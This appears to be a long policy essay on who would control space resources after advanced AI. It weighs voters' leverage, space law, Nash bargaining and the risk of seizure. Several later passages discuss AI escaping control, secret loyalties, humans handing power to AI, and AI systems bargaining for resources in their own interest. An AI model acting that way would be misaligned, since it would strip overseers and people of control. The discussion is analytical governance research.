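Human soldiers can also refuse orders. Fisher (2025) points out in *Liberty by Design*, a short book about AI and democracy, that most would not fire on civilians, which makes it harder for a commander to stage a coup. Government employees can resign or tell the press about illegal acts. A fully automated army or ministry would have nobody who could refuse, resign or speak out.

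The resource curse is uncertain evidence about AI. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Pensioners are another encouraging case. They do little paid work and no military service, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. However, Norway and the countries that pay generous pensions still need workers and soldiers, and no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens for anything.

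### Constitutions, advisers and dividends

A constitution could require the government to meet everyone's basic needs, as Drago and Laine suggest, and to keep holding elections. But someone has to enforce it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and using several suppliers of military AI so that no single one can deliver the whole army. Military AI would then refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers do now. This would fail if training didn't reliably produce law-abiding AI, or if someone had built a secret loyalty into it.

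A country could increase its population very quickly with digital citizens, artificial wombs and robots to raise children. If an international AI project gave every person one vote, the country that grew fastest could take control, so Forethought suggests deciding in advance how many votes each country gets.

AI advisers could help ordinary people understand what was happening to their power and how to protect it. An adviser might explain, for example, that a dull clause in a mining bill would decide who owned the asteroids. Drago and Laine also propose digital advocates, AI systems that tell politicians in detail what their constituents want. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to keep up with an automated executive branch. These tools would help people who still had some power, but advice alone gives nobody a reason to obey those people. People would also have to trust the company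 that trained their adviser, even though that company might want to own the asteroids.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article, describes Plan A, a scenario in which AI does about 85% of the work by 2035 and the economy roughly doubles every year. The US government uses revenue from AI and robots to pay each American a dividend of around $1 million a year. People with that much money could fund campaigns, move abroad or buy shares. But a dividend gives them only a right to income, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could cut it off.

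Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that would own part of the most automated companies and pay a fixed percentage to citizens. If its shares carried votes, the public would also have some control, although the founders of a company like Anthropic or SpaceX would still be in charge. They also worry that a country that taxed AI to support its people would fall behind countries that didn't. Plan A avoids much of this problem by limiting the AI race first.

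### What voters could move in 2026

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 tested how well voters can resist the AI industry while governments still need voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

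Campaign spending worked better in the primaries. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, lost a House primary after heavy tech spending against him. The two biggest networks of AI campaign groups spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The industry had largely retreated once it saw how unpopular it was. It could also afford to spend far more, since Musk's $224 million was about a three-thousandth of the value of his SpaceX stake.

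Voters had their clearest effect on data centres. Candidates who campaigned on unease about them unseated Republicans in Texas and Ohio, and sceptics won governorships in at least half a dozen states, according to PYMNTS's *Democratic Sweep Could Slow AI Build Out* (2026). Most local ballot measures to restrict data centres also passed. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a sceptical analysis by a libertarian think tank, notes that 21 of these were in Ohio, and that some only required approval for new buildings. Companies can also avoid local referendums by building elsewhere. Cato cites Google's expansion in Malaysia and Musk's renewed talk of data centres in space.

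Polls suggest there is more discontent with AI to draw on. In a survey reported by GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), 26% of voters viewed AI positively. About half of both Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about it, and 63% of Americans expected it to reduce employment. But according to HR News, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

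From January 2027, Democrats in Congress will be able to investigate AI companies by calling hearings and issuing subpoenas. Passing new laws will be harder because President Trump can veto them until January 2029, most need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about licensing and taxation (*Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, National Law Review, 2026). The most likely early result is therefore more information about what the companies are doing, which Congress would need before deciding anything about space.

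None of this is strong evidence about who would divide space resources in 2040. Voters were angry about electricity bills and jobs, which they could see, and no major race was decided by the question of who should own the asteroids. Voters also still worked, paid taxes and served in the army, so the election could not show what happens when a government doesn't need their labor, taxes or military service. The vote also took place in only one country. Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections, so any share that China won in a deal would go to a government they could not vote out.

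Voters may also choose to give up power. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AI project.

The timing of an intelligence explosion matters as much as public opinion. Americans will elect a president three times before 2040, but if the explosion came in 2027, it would happen before they voted in another national election.

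### The four groups in two possible worlds

If one AI project is far ahead, a few people could make the decisions before most governments understand the situation. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making AI research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and creating what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate version of deterrence by sabotage. In the plan, most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development by 2030, according to ITmedia.

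Plan A gives voters more time, but it doesn't remove the intelligence curse. AI takes over most work by 2035, five years before superintelligence, so citizens would have to secure their rights and dividends early and then keep them without the power to strike.

| Group | One project far ahead | Plan A's managed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | One leader might decide almost alone, unless the government took over the project in time | Each runs one of dozens of companies and can bargain but not dictate |
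| Shareholders | They could own a fortune on paper, but would depend on the winner to honour it | Courts and markets probably still protect their income, which many companies' owners share |
| Governments | The project's home government has the best chance of control, and others lose their leverage as the lead grows | The United States and China have the most power, while chip producers and other members of the consortium have some |
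| Electorates | At best, one country's voters have a say, and only if their government controls the project and still answers to them | Voters in democracies have several elections in which to set rules, but their labour loses most of its value before 2040 |

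## What space law settles and what it leaves open

Nearly every country that can launch a rocket belongs to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty doesn't set shares in space resources or give any body the authority to set them, so bargaining power matters more. The policy researcher Ely Sandler explains in Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue* (2026) that the treaty grew out of Cold War arms control. The governments that drafted it worried more about nuclear weapons in orbit than about asteroid mining.

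### The Outer Space Treaty

The treaty is six pages long in the United Nations (2002) edition. It sets no limit on how far into space it applies, so on its face it covers the farthest galaxy as well as the Moon.

Under Article I, countries must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and space is "the province of all mankind". A poor country might read this as a right to a share, but the treaty contains no formula for calculating it and names nobody to collect or pay it. The same article leaves every state free to use space and to enter all areas of celestial bodies, a freedom worth most to states with rockets. Article I does give weaker states one fairly definite argument, which is that a country using interceptors in orbit to keep its rivals on the ground would be denying them the access the article guarantees.

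Article II bans national appropriation of space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. A state therefore could not come to own territory in space by occupying it for long enough, as states often have on Earth.

Article VI makes it difficult for a company to claim land on Mars for itself, even though Article II mentions only "national" appropriation. States are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them. A land claim is also worth little unless some government enforces it, and a government that did so would arguably be appropriating the land. Companies do, however, keep ownership of their equipment. Under Article VIII, landing an object or building it on a celestial body doesn't change who owns it, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. A company could therefore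 own a lunar factory for a century and have much of what a landowner has, without owning the ground beneath it.

Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with others. Sandler points out that nobody has defined due regard, and a state that has consulted may go ahead anyway.

Under the treaty's last articles, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the rest of the world could not vote to make the United States or China share. Any member can also leave on a year's notice, as Blaze Media's *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (2026) urges the United States to do. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the treaty, so leaving might not free a country from it completely. During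 an intelligence explosion, waiting a year could set a law-abiding state back by the equivalent of a decade of ordinary progress. A government that foresaw this could give notice early, but that would reveal its intentions to rivals.

### Whether extraction is appropriation

*Race for Space Law*, by Ari, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two ways lawyers read Article II. On the narrow reading, states may not claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, but anyone may keep what they dig up. On the wide reading, the ban also covers the extracted material.

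Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that Article I lets states "use" space, and that a fishing boat owns its catch without owning the sea. Supporters of the wide reading can answer that Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that extraction implies ownership and so conflicts with the treaty. According to Ari, early drafts of the treaty also suggest that its drafters intended the wide reading.

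Past practice doesn't settle the matter. The rocks that Neil Armstrong brought back in 1969 became NASA's property, which favours the narrow reading. In 1973 President Nixon shared fragments of Moon rock with 135 foreign heads of state, but a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and Ari doubts that Nixon felt legally obliged to share. In any case, a small quantity of scientific samples is poor evidence about industrial-scale mining.

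The comparison with fishing also fails at the scale that matters here. A fishing boat leaves the sea for others to use, but a company that turned an entire asteroid into machinery would have used up the territory that nobody may appropriate. Someone could therefore accept the narrow reading for a few tonnes of lunar ice and still reject it for a whole asteroid.

A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles. Its October 2025 draft included a possible addition stating that extraction "does not inherently" amount to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this line among proposals on which members had no common understanding. The group published a tidier draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before April 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy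 of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks the principles may become the foundation of international law on space resources. However, they would not be binding, and because the group works by consensus, any major space power can keep out a rule it dislikes.

### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979, a United Nations treaty, treats space resources as shared property. It declares the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and applies the same rule to the rest of the solar system beyond Earth. It bars any state, company or person from owning resources in place. When mining is about to become feasible, its members must set up an international regime that shares the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for those who contributed to the exploration.

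The Moon Agreement needed five ratifications to enter into force and did not get them until 1984, according to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it now, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Joining would have committed countries that hoped to mine to sharing before they knew the terms, and countries without rockets might have had the votes to set those terms. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, lobbied against the agreement.

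One member, Saudi Arabia, has since left. It gave notice in January 2023 without stating a reason, some months after signing the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles that is friendlier to mining. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belonged to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords, according to Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Colombia's declaration on the agreement shows that a claim has little effect without the power to enforce it. In 2024 Colombia reaffirmed that the stretch of geostationary orbit corresponding to its territory is part of Colombia, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. Other countries' satellites continue to use that orbit.

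### The 2015 US law and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell any space resource they obtain commercially, as long as they respect US international obligations. The law also disclaims any US sovereignty over celestial bodies. In effect, Congress adopted the narrow reading of Article II for Americans. It was the first legislature to do so, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Liechtenstein have since passed similar laws.

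Companies wanted such laws because investors are reluctant to fund a mine whose output they might not own. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel considers the American law less important for its content than as a sign of change in how states make space law and who makes it. National laws don't bind other countries, but if enough countries pass them and nobody objects effectively, they become evidence that the narrow reading is correct.

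In April 2020 President Trump signed an order stating that the United States does not regard space as a global commons. *Roskosmos oskarża Trumpa o "tworzenie podstaw do podboju planet"*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reported that Russia's space agency condemned "attempts to appropriate" space and that the Kremlin called any privatisation of it unacceptable. The Artemis Accords followed that October. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and the possible addition to the later UN draft uses much the same wording. The word "inherently" leaves room to argue that some extraction does constitute national appropriation.

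The accords are voluntary, and a country can sign them without joining NASA's Artemis programme to return people to the Moon. They grew from eight signatories in 2020 to 76 by October 2026, according to Jardine in *Lunar Takes #2*. They also provide for safety zones, which are areas around a landing site or other operation that other spacecraft should avoid, partly because landers throw up damaging dust. But the ice at the lunar poles lies in a few small areas, and a safety zone around the best of it could work much like a property line. *Can current space law handle the new space age?* reports that it is still unsettled how large these zones may be, how long they may last, and what counts as appropriating a resource.

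### China's alternative

China prefers, at least officially, to make space law through the United Nations. Outside the UN, it relies on projects such as the International Lunar Research Station, a planned Moon base that China and Russia lead and eleven other states have joined. China's space agency has signed more than 170 cooperation agreements for the station, and the plans include mining ice and helium-3, a possible fusion fuel. Ari expects China to influence the rules mainly by arriving early and doing things that later arrivals copy.

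China has no equivalent of the 2015 US law. Its space industry is largely under state control, and experts quoted by Ari think the government avoids such a law partly because it might restrict the state's ownership of resources. A 2011 US law bars NASA from working with Chinese government bodies, so the two most capable countries have barely discussed mining with each other. But the two camps overlap. Serbia, for example, was already part of the Chinese-led station when it signed the accords, according to *Serbia and Mauritius joined the Artemis Agreements*.

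### The November 2026 proclamation

On 3 November 2026, President Trump signed the "American Declaration of Freedom in Space". It calls space the "province of all humans" and proclaims that American citizens may explore, develop and settle the solar system under US law.

The proclamation has almost no legal force. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that it contains no funding, programmes or instructions to federal agencies. By contrast, the White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), an executive order, gave officials 60 days to issue guidance on nuclear power in space. The proclamation also keeps settlement within the country's international obligations, so it doesn't make the United States the owner of anything, as Fakti.bg's *Trump Announces Who Owns the Solar System* (2026) points out. Even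 the part about US law adds less than it seems to, since Article VIII already gives the United States jurisdiction over people aboard the spacecraft it registers. The proclamation's main legal use may come later. If other governments don't object to it, American lawyers could cite it as evidence of what states believe the law permits.

### A company dismantles an asteroid

Suppose an American company sends robots to an asteroid one kilometre across and turns half of its roughly one billion tonnes into solar collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre. The collectors would cover roughly 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. At Earth's distance from the Sun and 20% efficiency, they would produce around seven times as much power as humanity uses today.

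| Who objects | Where | What they could get |
|---|---|---|
| An American rival that had surveyed the asteroid | A US court | Probably nothing, because the 2015 law protects resources a company has obtained, and a survey obtains none |
| A foreign company with a probe on the asteroid | Its own government, which can bring a claim against the United States | Compensation for a wrecked probe if the American side was at fault, but none for the lost asteroid |
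| A foreign government that thinks the project breaks Article II | Consultations, or the International Court of Justice if the United States agrees | Talks, and a judgment only if the United States accepts the court's jurisdiction |
| People in countries without a space programme | Their own government, which can raise the matter at the UN General Assembly | A resolution or an advisory opinion from the court, neither of which binds the United States |
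| The US government | Its own regulators and courts | Refusal of a licence, fines or seizure of the company's assets on Earth |

The first row follows the old rule of capture, under which a hunter owns an animal only after catching it. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* applies this rule to a NASA contract that the company TransAstra won in 2023 to build an inflatable bag for enclosing objects in space. Such a rule would give an asteroid to whoever has the fastest robots.

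The Liability Convention of 1972 governs compensation for injury and damage to property. The foreign government would have to show fault, since strict liability applies only to damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight. If the two governments couldn't agree, a claims commission could decide, but its award would be binding only if both had agreed to that beforehand.

The foreign government would find it hard to get a hearing on Article II. The Outer Space Treaty gives no court jurisdiction over disputes. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China and Russia don't accept it either, so a case against any of the three would need that country's special consent or another treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. All three can also veto action by the UN Security Council. Even a successful case would come too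 late to restore the asteroid.

The legal status of the finished collectors would also be unclear. Article VIII covers objects launched into space or built on a celestial body, and Article XII lets other states inspect installations on such bodies. Collectors orbiting the Sun, made from an asteroid that no longer exists, fit neither description well. The company would presumably argue that American jurisdiction over the original robots extends to whatever they build. If self-replicating factories did most of the building, jurisdiction over nearly everything in space might depend on that argument.

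That leaves the company's own government as the only objector with a quick and effective remedy. The US regulator heard the objections to SpaceX's plan for orbital data centres and approved it.

### The seabed comparison

The deep seabed beyond national waters already has the kind of regime that the Moon Agreement promised for space. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls access. A company needs a member state to sponsor it. In the basic arrangement, it must propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Under the same rule, a company that wanted one asteroid would have to survey two and give one up. Seabed miners are also to pay royalties, which the Authority shares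 out.

Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, tends to favour this model for resources near Earth. She thinks a rival proposal, which would give states tradable mining rights, risks strengthening national appropriation.

The seabed regime's history makes it a less encouraging precedent. Industrial countries disliked the original terms and stayed out. In 1994 the other states rewrote the terms, dropping the limits on production and the duty to transfer technology to developing countries, and guaranteeing the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council. The industrial countries won better terms because they could do without the agreement, which gave them bargaining power. The United States still has not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority, and within days a subsidiary of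 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permits.

The Authority has issued exploration contracts, but no company had begun commercial mining in international waters by 2025. High costs and uncertain metal prices explain some of that restraint, so it's weak evidence that the rules work. Seabed minerals are also worth far less than an asteroid belt, and a country that would not share them seems unlikely to share the belt just because a treaty requires it to.

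### How much the law would restrain a powerful actor

Law restrains people who need something from others. A mining company today needs investors, insurers, customers and a launch licence, all of which are harder to get if its title to what it mines is doubtful. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for ownership. Much of this restraint would disappear if a company or government had robots that could build more robots from local material, because it would then need little outside money and few customers.

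In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, Cassandra Steer defends the treaty as a constitution whose lasting principles need more detailed rules under them. Hasin (2023), in *From "Space Law" to "Space Governance"*, argues that legal scholars overestimate how much authority the existing rules have, how long they will last, and how much they can influence what states do. Hasin's view fits the asteroid case better because the treaty has no courts or police to enforce it, as a national constitution normally does.

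The treaty probably does prevent governments from drawing borders on the Moon or Mars, the crudest kind of division. Governments have kept to this for almost sixty years, though territory there would have been useless to them for most of that time. The law mostly supplies arguments about who gets the material, and these have some value in bargaining. A country with no rockets can present its demand for a share as a right under Article I, which makes it easier for many such countries to demand the same thing together, and for officials and voters in the leading country to support them.

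The wording of Article II could matter more if developers trained AI systems to obey the law, as Forethought proposes for military AI. Such a system would refuse to claim Mars for its owner. If asked to dismantle an asteroid, it would have to choose between two readings of the article that lawyers still dispute. A developer that wanted the asteroid could have trained the system to prefer the narrow reading.

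## Why bargaining power would probably decide the division

Existing law gives countries and companies arguments about who should own what in space, but no court could make the strongest of them hand anything over. Since nobody can impose a division, the strongest would have to agree to one, and they are unlikely to accept much less than they could get without an agreement. Bargaining power would therefore probably decide who gets what.

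### The argument step by step

No police force has authority over the United States and China, and the distances in space would make one harder to create. Forethought argues that each settled star system would need its own enforcement, since punishment from another galaxy would come far too late. The Space Governance Plan, which Forethought quotes, suggests that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop its colony from seizing other people's resources. The nightwatchmen could protect a division once it existed, but someone would first have to decide who owned what, and whoever could launch probes would have to agree to put the nightwatchmen on board.

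A UN vote for equal shares of the asteroids would not change what the robots do unless their owners went along with it, and nobody else's consent is required. Even in Plan A, a scenario its planners wrote as a best case, the United States and China bring other countries, which lack leverage, into their AI agreement as observers with hardly any real vote, in exchange for a share of the benefits. Alexander admits in *Introducing Plan A* that this isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture".

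A party with power will turn down a rule that gives it much less than its fallback. It might also accept a rule and break it later, once its fallback has improved. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years, the American economy is nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. A division that both governments found acceptable at the beginning would then give the United States far less than it could take. The United States might still keep its word out of principle, or because breaking it would lose the country trade and trust, but these motives would have to outweigh a temptation that grew every year.

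### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two parties would divide something if their agreement met four conditions. The parties waste nothing, and if their positions are identical, they get identical amounts. The division doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its benefit, and it stays the same if an option they would have rejected disappears.

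Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under it, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks, with neither getting less than its fallback. If their fallbacks are *a* and *b*, and they get *x* and *y*, that product is (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

Suppose two governments are dividing 100 units of space resources. Without a deal, the stronger would end up with 50 and the weaker with 10, and they would lose the other 40 to duplicated effort, sabotage and fighting. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains from a deal, gives them 70 and 30. Each gains 20, so the product is 400. At 75 and 25, the gains would be 25 and 15, and the product would be 375. An equal division would give the stronger government 50, the same as it would get without a deal, so it would have no reason to sign.

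When both parties value each unit equally, the first party's share of the 100 units is 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the first and second parties' fallbacks. Each unit a party adds to its own fallback therefore gets it half a unit more in the agreement and leaves the other party with half a unit less.

If a third group, the rest of the world, can neither take anything nor stop the other two, the two governments still settle on 70 and 30, and the third group gets nothing. Besides having no rockets, it has no veto. If the others needed its signature, Nash's rule would split the gain of 40 equally among the three, and the shares would be about 63, 23 and 13, with the 13 going to the third group even though it still couldn't launch anything.

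### Why being easily satisfied lowers a share

So far each party has valued every unit equally, but Nash's rule uses utility, a number for how much a party values an outcome. Suppose both fallbacks are zero. One party is a government that mainly wants its citizens to live well. Its utility is the square root of its share, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much to it. The other party wants as much as possible, and its utility equals its share. If the government gets *x* of the 100 units, the product of the two utilities is √*x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is a third of the total. The government, which is easier to satisfy, therefore gets about 33 units, and the other party gets about 67.

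Bargaining power would probably decide the division because the two parties would take different risks to avoid giving way. Suppose they start from an equal split of 100 units and the second party demands 60. It would accept up to a 17% chance of ending up with nothing to get 60 instead of 50. The first party would accept only about an 11% chance of that to keep 50 instead of settling for 40. It has more to lose from a breakdown than from a concession, so it gives in first. In the extreme case, if a single unit would completely satisfy one party, that party gets one unit and the other gets 99.

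Some people do seem hard to satisfy. Landymore (2026) reports in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has said he is doing just that. People could also have more serious reasons for wanting so much. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that people tire of bigger mansions, but that the years of life and thought available to someone might grow almost in proportion to the energy they controlled. Someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would always have a use for another galaxy.

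Another reasonable rule, developed later by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, measured in utility. It gives the easily satisfied party 38 instead of the 33 it gets under Nash's rule, but still divides the first example 70 to 30. Disagreement about the rule could itself prevent a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AI systems from different developers might follow different bargaining rules, so one might reject an offer the other considers fair. The numbers in these examples are therefore only illustrations, but under both rules a party does better if it has a strong fallback or a large appetite.

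### Taking resources first

A party that could reach space resources before anyone else might take them. Forethought describes a free-for-all in which people may use whatever they can grab and defend. Everyone would then have reason to race, and might burn much of a star's energy to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light. Nobody knows how much a race would waste. If it wasted a lot, the racers would have a strong reason to make a deal to avoid the waste. This waste is part of the 40 missing units in the first example.

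A leader gains more by seizing resources than by bargaining when a deal would save little, or when it can finish before anyone responds. Suppose two countries send identical self-replicating factories to the asteroid belt, a year apart. If the number of factories doubles every two years, the first country will have about 59% of the total when the material runs out. If it doubles every three months, the first country will have about 94%, and offering its rival the remaining 6% would give the rival nothing it wouldn't get anyway. The leader may also improve its designs faster, because an early start gives it more chances to test robots in space, an advantage Parrack and Davidson discuss on Forethought's podcast.

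The weaker country could still get a larger share by threatening sabotage on Earth, even if it couldn't reach the leader's factories in space. Seizing resources is therefore most attractive to a party that can also protect itself at home, or that can get far ahead before its rivals understand what it is doing.

Low Earth orbit is already divided partly by who arrives first, since later companies will have to fit their satellites around any that SpaceX launches under its new licence. Common Dreams puts the planned total at about 80 times the number of satellites active today, and likens the licence to the enclosure of Britain's common land. The comparison to enclosure overstates SpaceX's legal rights, because the licence lasts 15 years and gives the company no ownership of the orbits.

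Seizure and bargaining both reward power, and people with no power get nothing from either. But the weaker of two capable parties may get much less from seizure. A country that would have got 30 units of resources in a negotiation might get 6 in a race to seize them.

### Whether property would survive superintelligence

Today's wealth may not bring bargaining power over space. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies, on the grounds that property has always depended on somebody's power to enforce it. The Aztecs were rich, but they couldn't stop the Spanish from taking their wealth. A chief executive whose superintelligence obeyed only him would be unlikely to resign because the board invoked the company's rules. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth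 that existed when it arrived.

Alexander raises a similar doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. AI might change the world so much that normal property relations lose all meaning, or it might kill everyone.

Mowshowitz examines the opposite view in *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel expect that once robots can replace all workers, nearly all income will go to the owners of robots and other capital. Those who invest best will own more and more, until some of them own galaxies. Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their assumptions but doubts several of them. People would have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions in a world of far cleverer machines, and everyone would have to respect private property forever, on any scale. He also points out that Trammell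 and Patel themselves call for aggressive wealth taxes, which would infringe private property to some degree.

Respecting property does avoid the losses that come from fighting over everything. Many animals defend their own territory and keep out of their neighbours', and in simple game-theory models this habit does better than always fighting or always giving way. AI systems might want a similar convention among themselves, but they could respect each other's property without respecting people's, just as people buy and sell forests without consulting the animals that live there. Human ownership is more likely to survive if AI systems keep obeying the law throughout the transition, because the courts would then never stop working.

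The objection is a strong reason to doubt that owning shares would be enough to secure space resources, but it doesn't weaken the case that bargaining power would decide the division. If courts stopped enforcing ownership, the resources would go to whoever directly controlled the AI systems, robots and rockets. A shareholder with a legal claim to half of everything would get roughly nothing if bargaining failed.

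### If AI systems hold the power

People may not be the ones who bargain. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't expect people to keep effective control of AI systems as these become superintelligent if the race continues. Others worry that people will give up control on purpose. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses planning to let AI take charge, and says that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, whom he quotes, thinks people should stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others.

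AI systems with goals of their own and the means to pursue them would be parties to the division. Humanity could then become the third group in the example, the one that gets nothing because nobody needs its agreement. Plan A allows for small-scale negotiation. If an AI escapes or nearly escapes from its data centre, people prepare to trade with it rather than treat it purely as an enemy.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says that AI systems with lasting, consistent goals should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property. An AI that owned land or shares would have some reason to support the laws that also protected human owners. But AI systems would probably be better investors than people, as Mowshowitz argues. If people and AI systems started with equal wealth, and human wealth grew 10% a year while AI wealth grew 20%,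 people would own just over 1% of the total after fifty years, even without any theft.

The argument would fail at its first step if a sufficiently powerful AI became the missing authority and imposed equal shares on governments that would never have agreed to them. Plan A goes some way towards this by giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040. But the governments have to agree to that handover, and Alexander expects each country either to give its AI systems its own values or to let companies and individuals do so. The systems then settle any conflicts by bargaining among themselves. They would bargain better than diplomats, but each would still represent someone with a stronger or weaker fallback.

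Human power would influence the division unless an AI that no leader could direct took control and wanted to be fair. This is possible, but few companies or governments would knowingly build such an AI, and one that escaped everyone's control by accident would be unlikely to value fairness.

### What norms have achieved against the strong

Strong countries and rich people often accept less than they could take. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers on the far future underestimate the institutions that let liberal societies defy earlier predictions of crisis. They expect markets and democracy to remain the best approach even after transformative AI and the settlement of space. Their case is strongest where courts and elections already work. They say less about how such institutions would come to bind two rival states that had never shared them.

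Experiments also show that people care about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. If both players were purely selfish, the first would offer a single coin and the second would accept it. But in the studies that the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, the average offer from Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%. In fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%.

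But the second player in this game has a veto. In the dictator game, where the other player has to take whatever is offered, people give away only a little over a quarter of the money on average, and many give nothing. Most of the world's population would be in that weaker position in dividing space. Even a quarter would be a great deal, but it's uncertain whether people who share a few dollars with a stranger would also share a galaxy.

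Norms can defeat powerful interests without removing their influence. A moral campaign led Britain to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833, against the wishes of rich and well-connected slave owners. But the owners still had enough bargaining power to secure all of the £20 million that Parliament paid in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received none.

A commenter on the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* gives religious toleration as a more hopeful example. Europeans fought many wars over religion before they agreed to tolerate each other's faiths, and the commenter thinks this agreement has worked better than most others. But rulers often accepted toleration only after long wars had shown that neither side could win, so the norm came after a balance of power.

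### Earlier divisions of new territory

In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. They were the two countries with ocean-going fleets and overseas ambitions. The people living there had no part in the treaty, and neither did France and England, which ignored the line once they had the ships to do so.

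The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 set rules for claiming the coasts of Africa, and no African government took part. European countries then drew most of the borders in treaties with each other. Unlike most of its neighbours, Ethiopia had a strong fallback if negotiations failed. It stayed independent largely because its army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896.

States have sometimes used a veto to win territorial concessions without military force. During the American Revolution, Virginia and several other states claimed huge territories in the west, while Maryland claimed none. The states' first constitution needed the consent of all thirteen, and Maryland refused to ratify it until Virginia agreed to give up its claims north of the Ohio River to the national government. Much of the land Virginia had claimed then became the common property of the states. The Native nations who lived there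 had no vote, and the new government took most of the land from them.

The sea is the best counterexample. CFR Education, a teaching site, explains that supporters of treating space as a global commons can point to much of the ocean, where governments negotiate the rules together. Closer to shore, the 1982 sea convention gives every coastal state the resources out to 200 nautical miles. Kiribati, a Pacific country with fewer than 150,000 people, has a zone larger than the land area of India, which it could never defend against a major navy. This division is very unequal, but it isn't proportional to power. It helped that the rule benefited some of the strongest countries as well as weak ones, since it gives the United States and France the two largest zones in the world.

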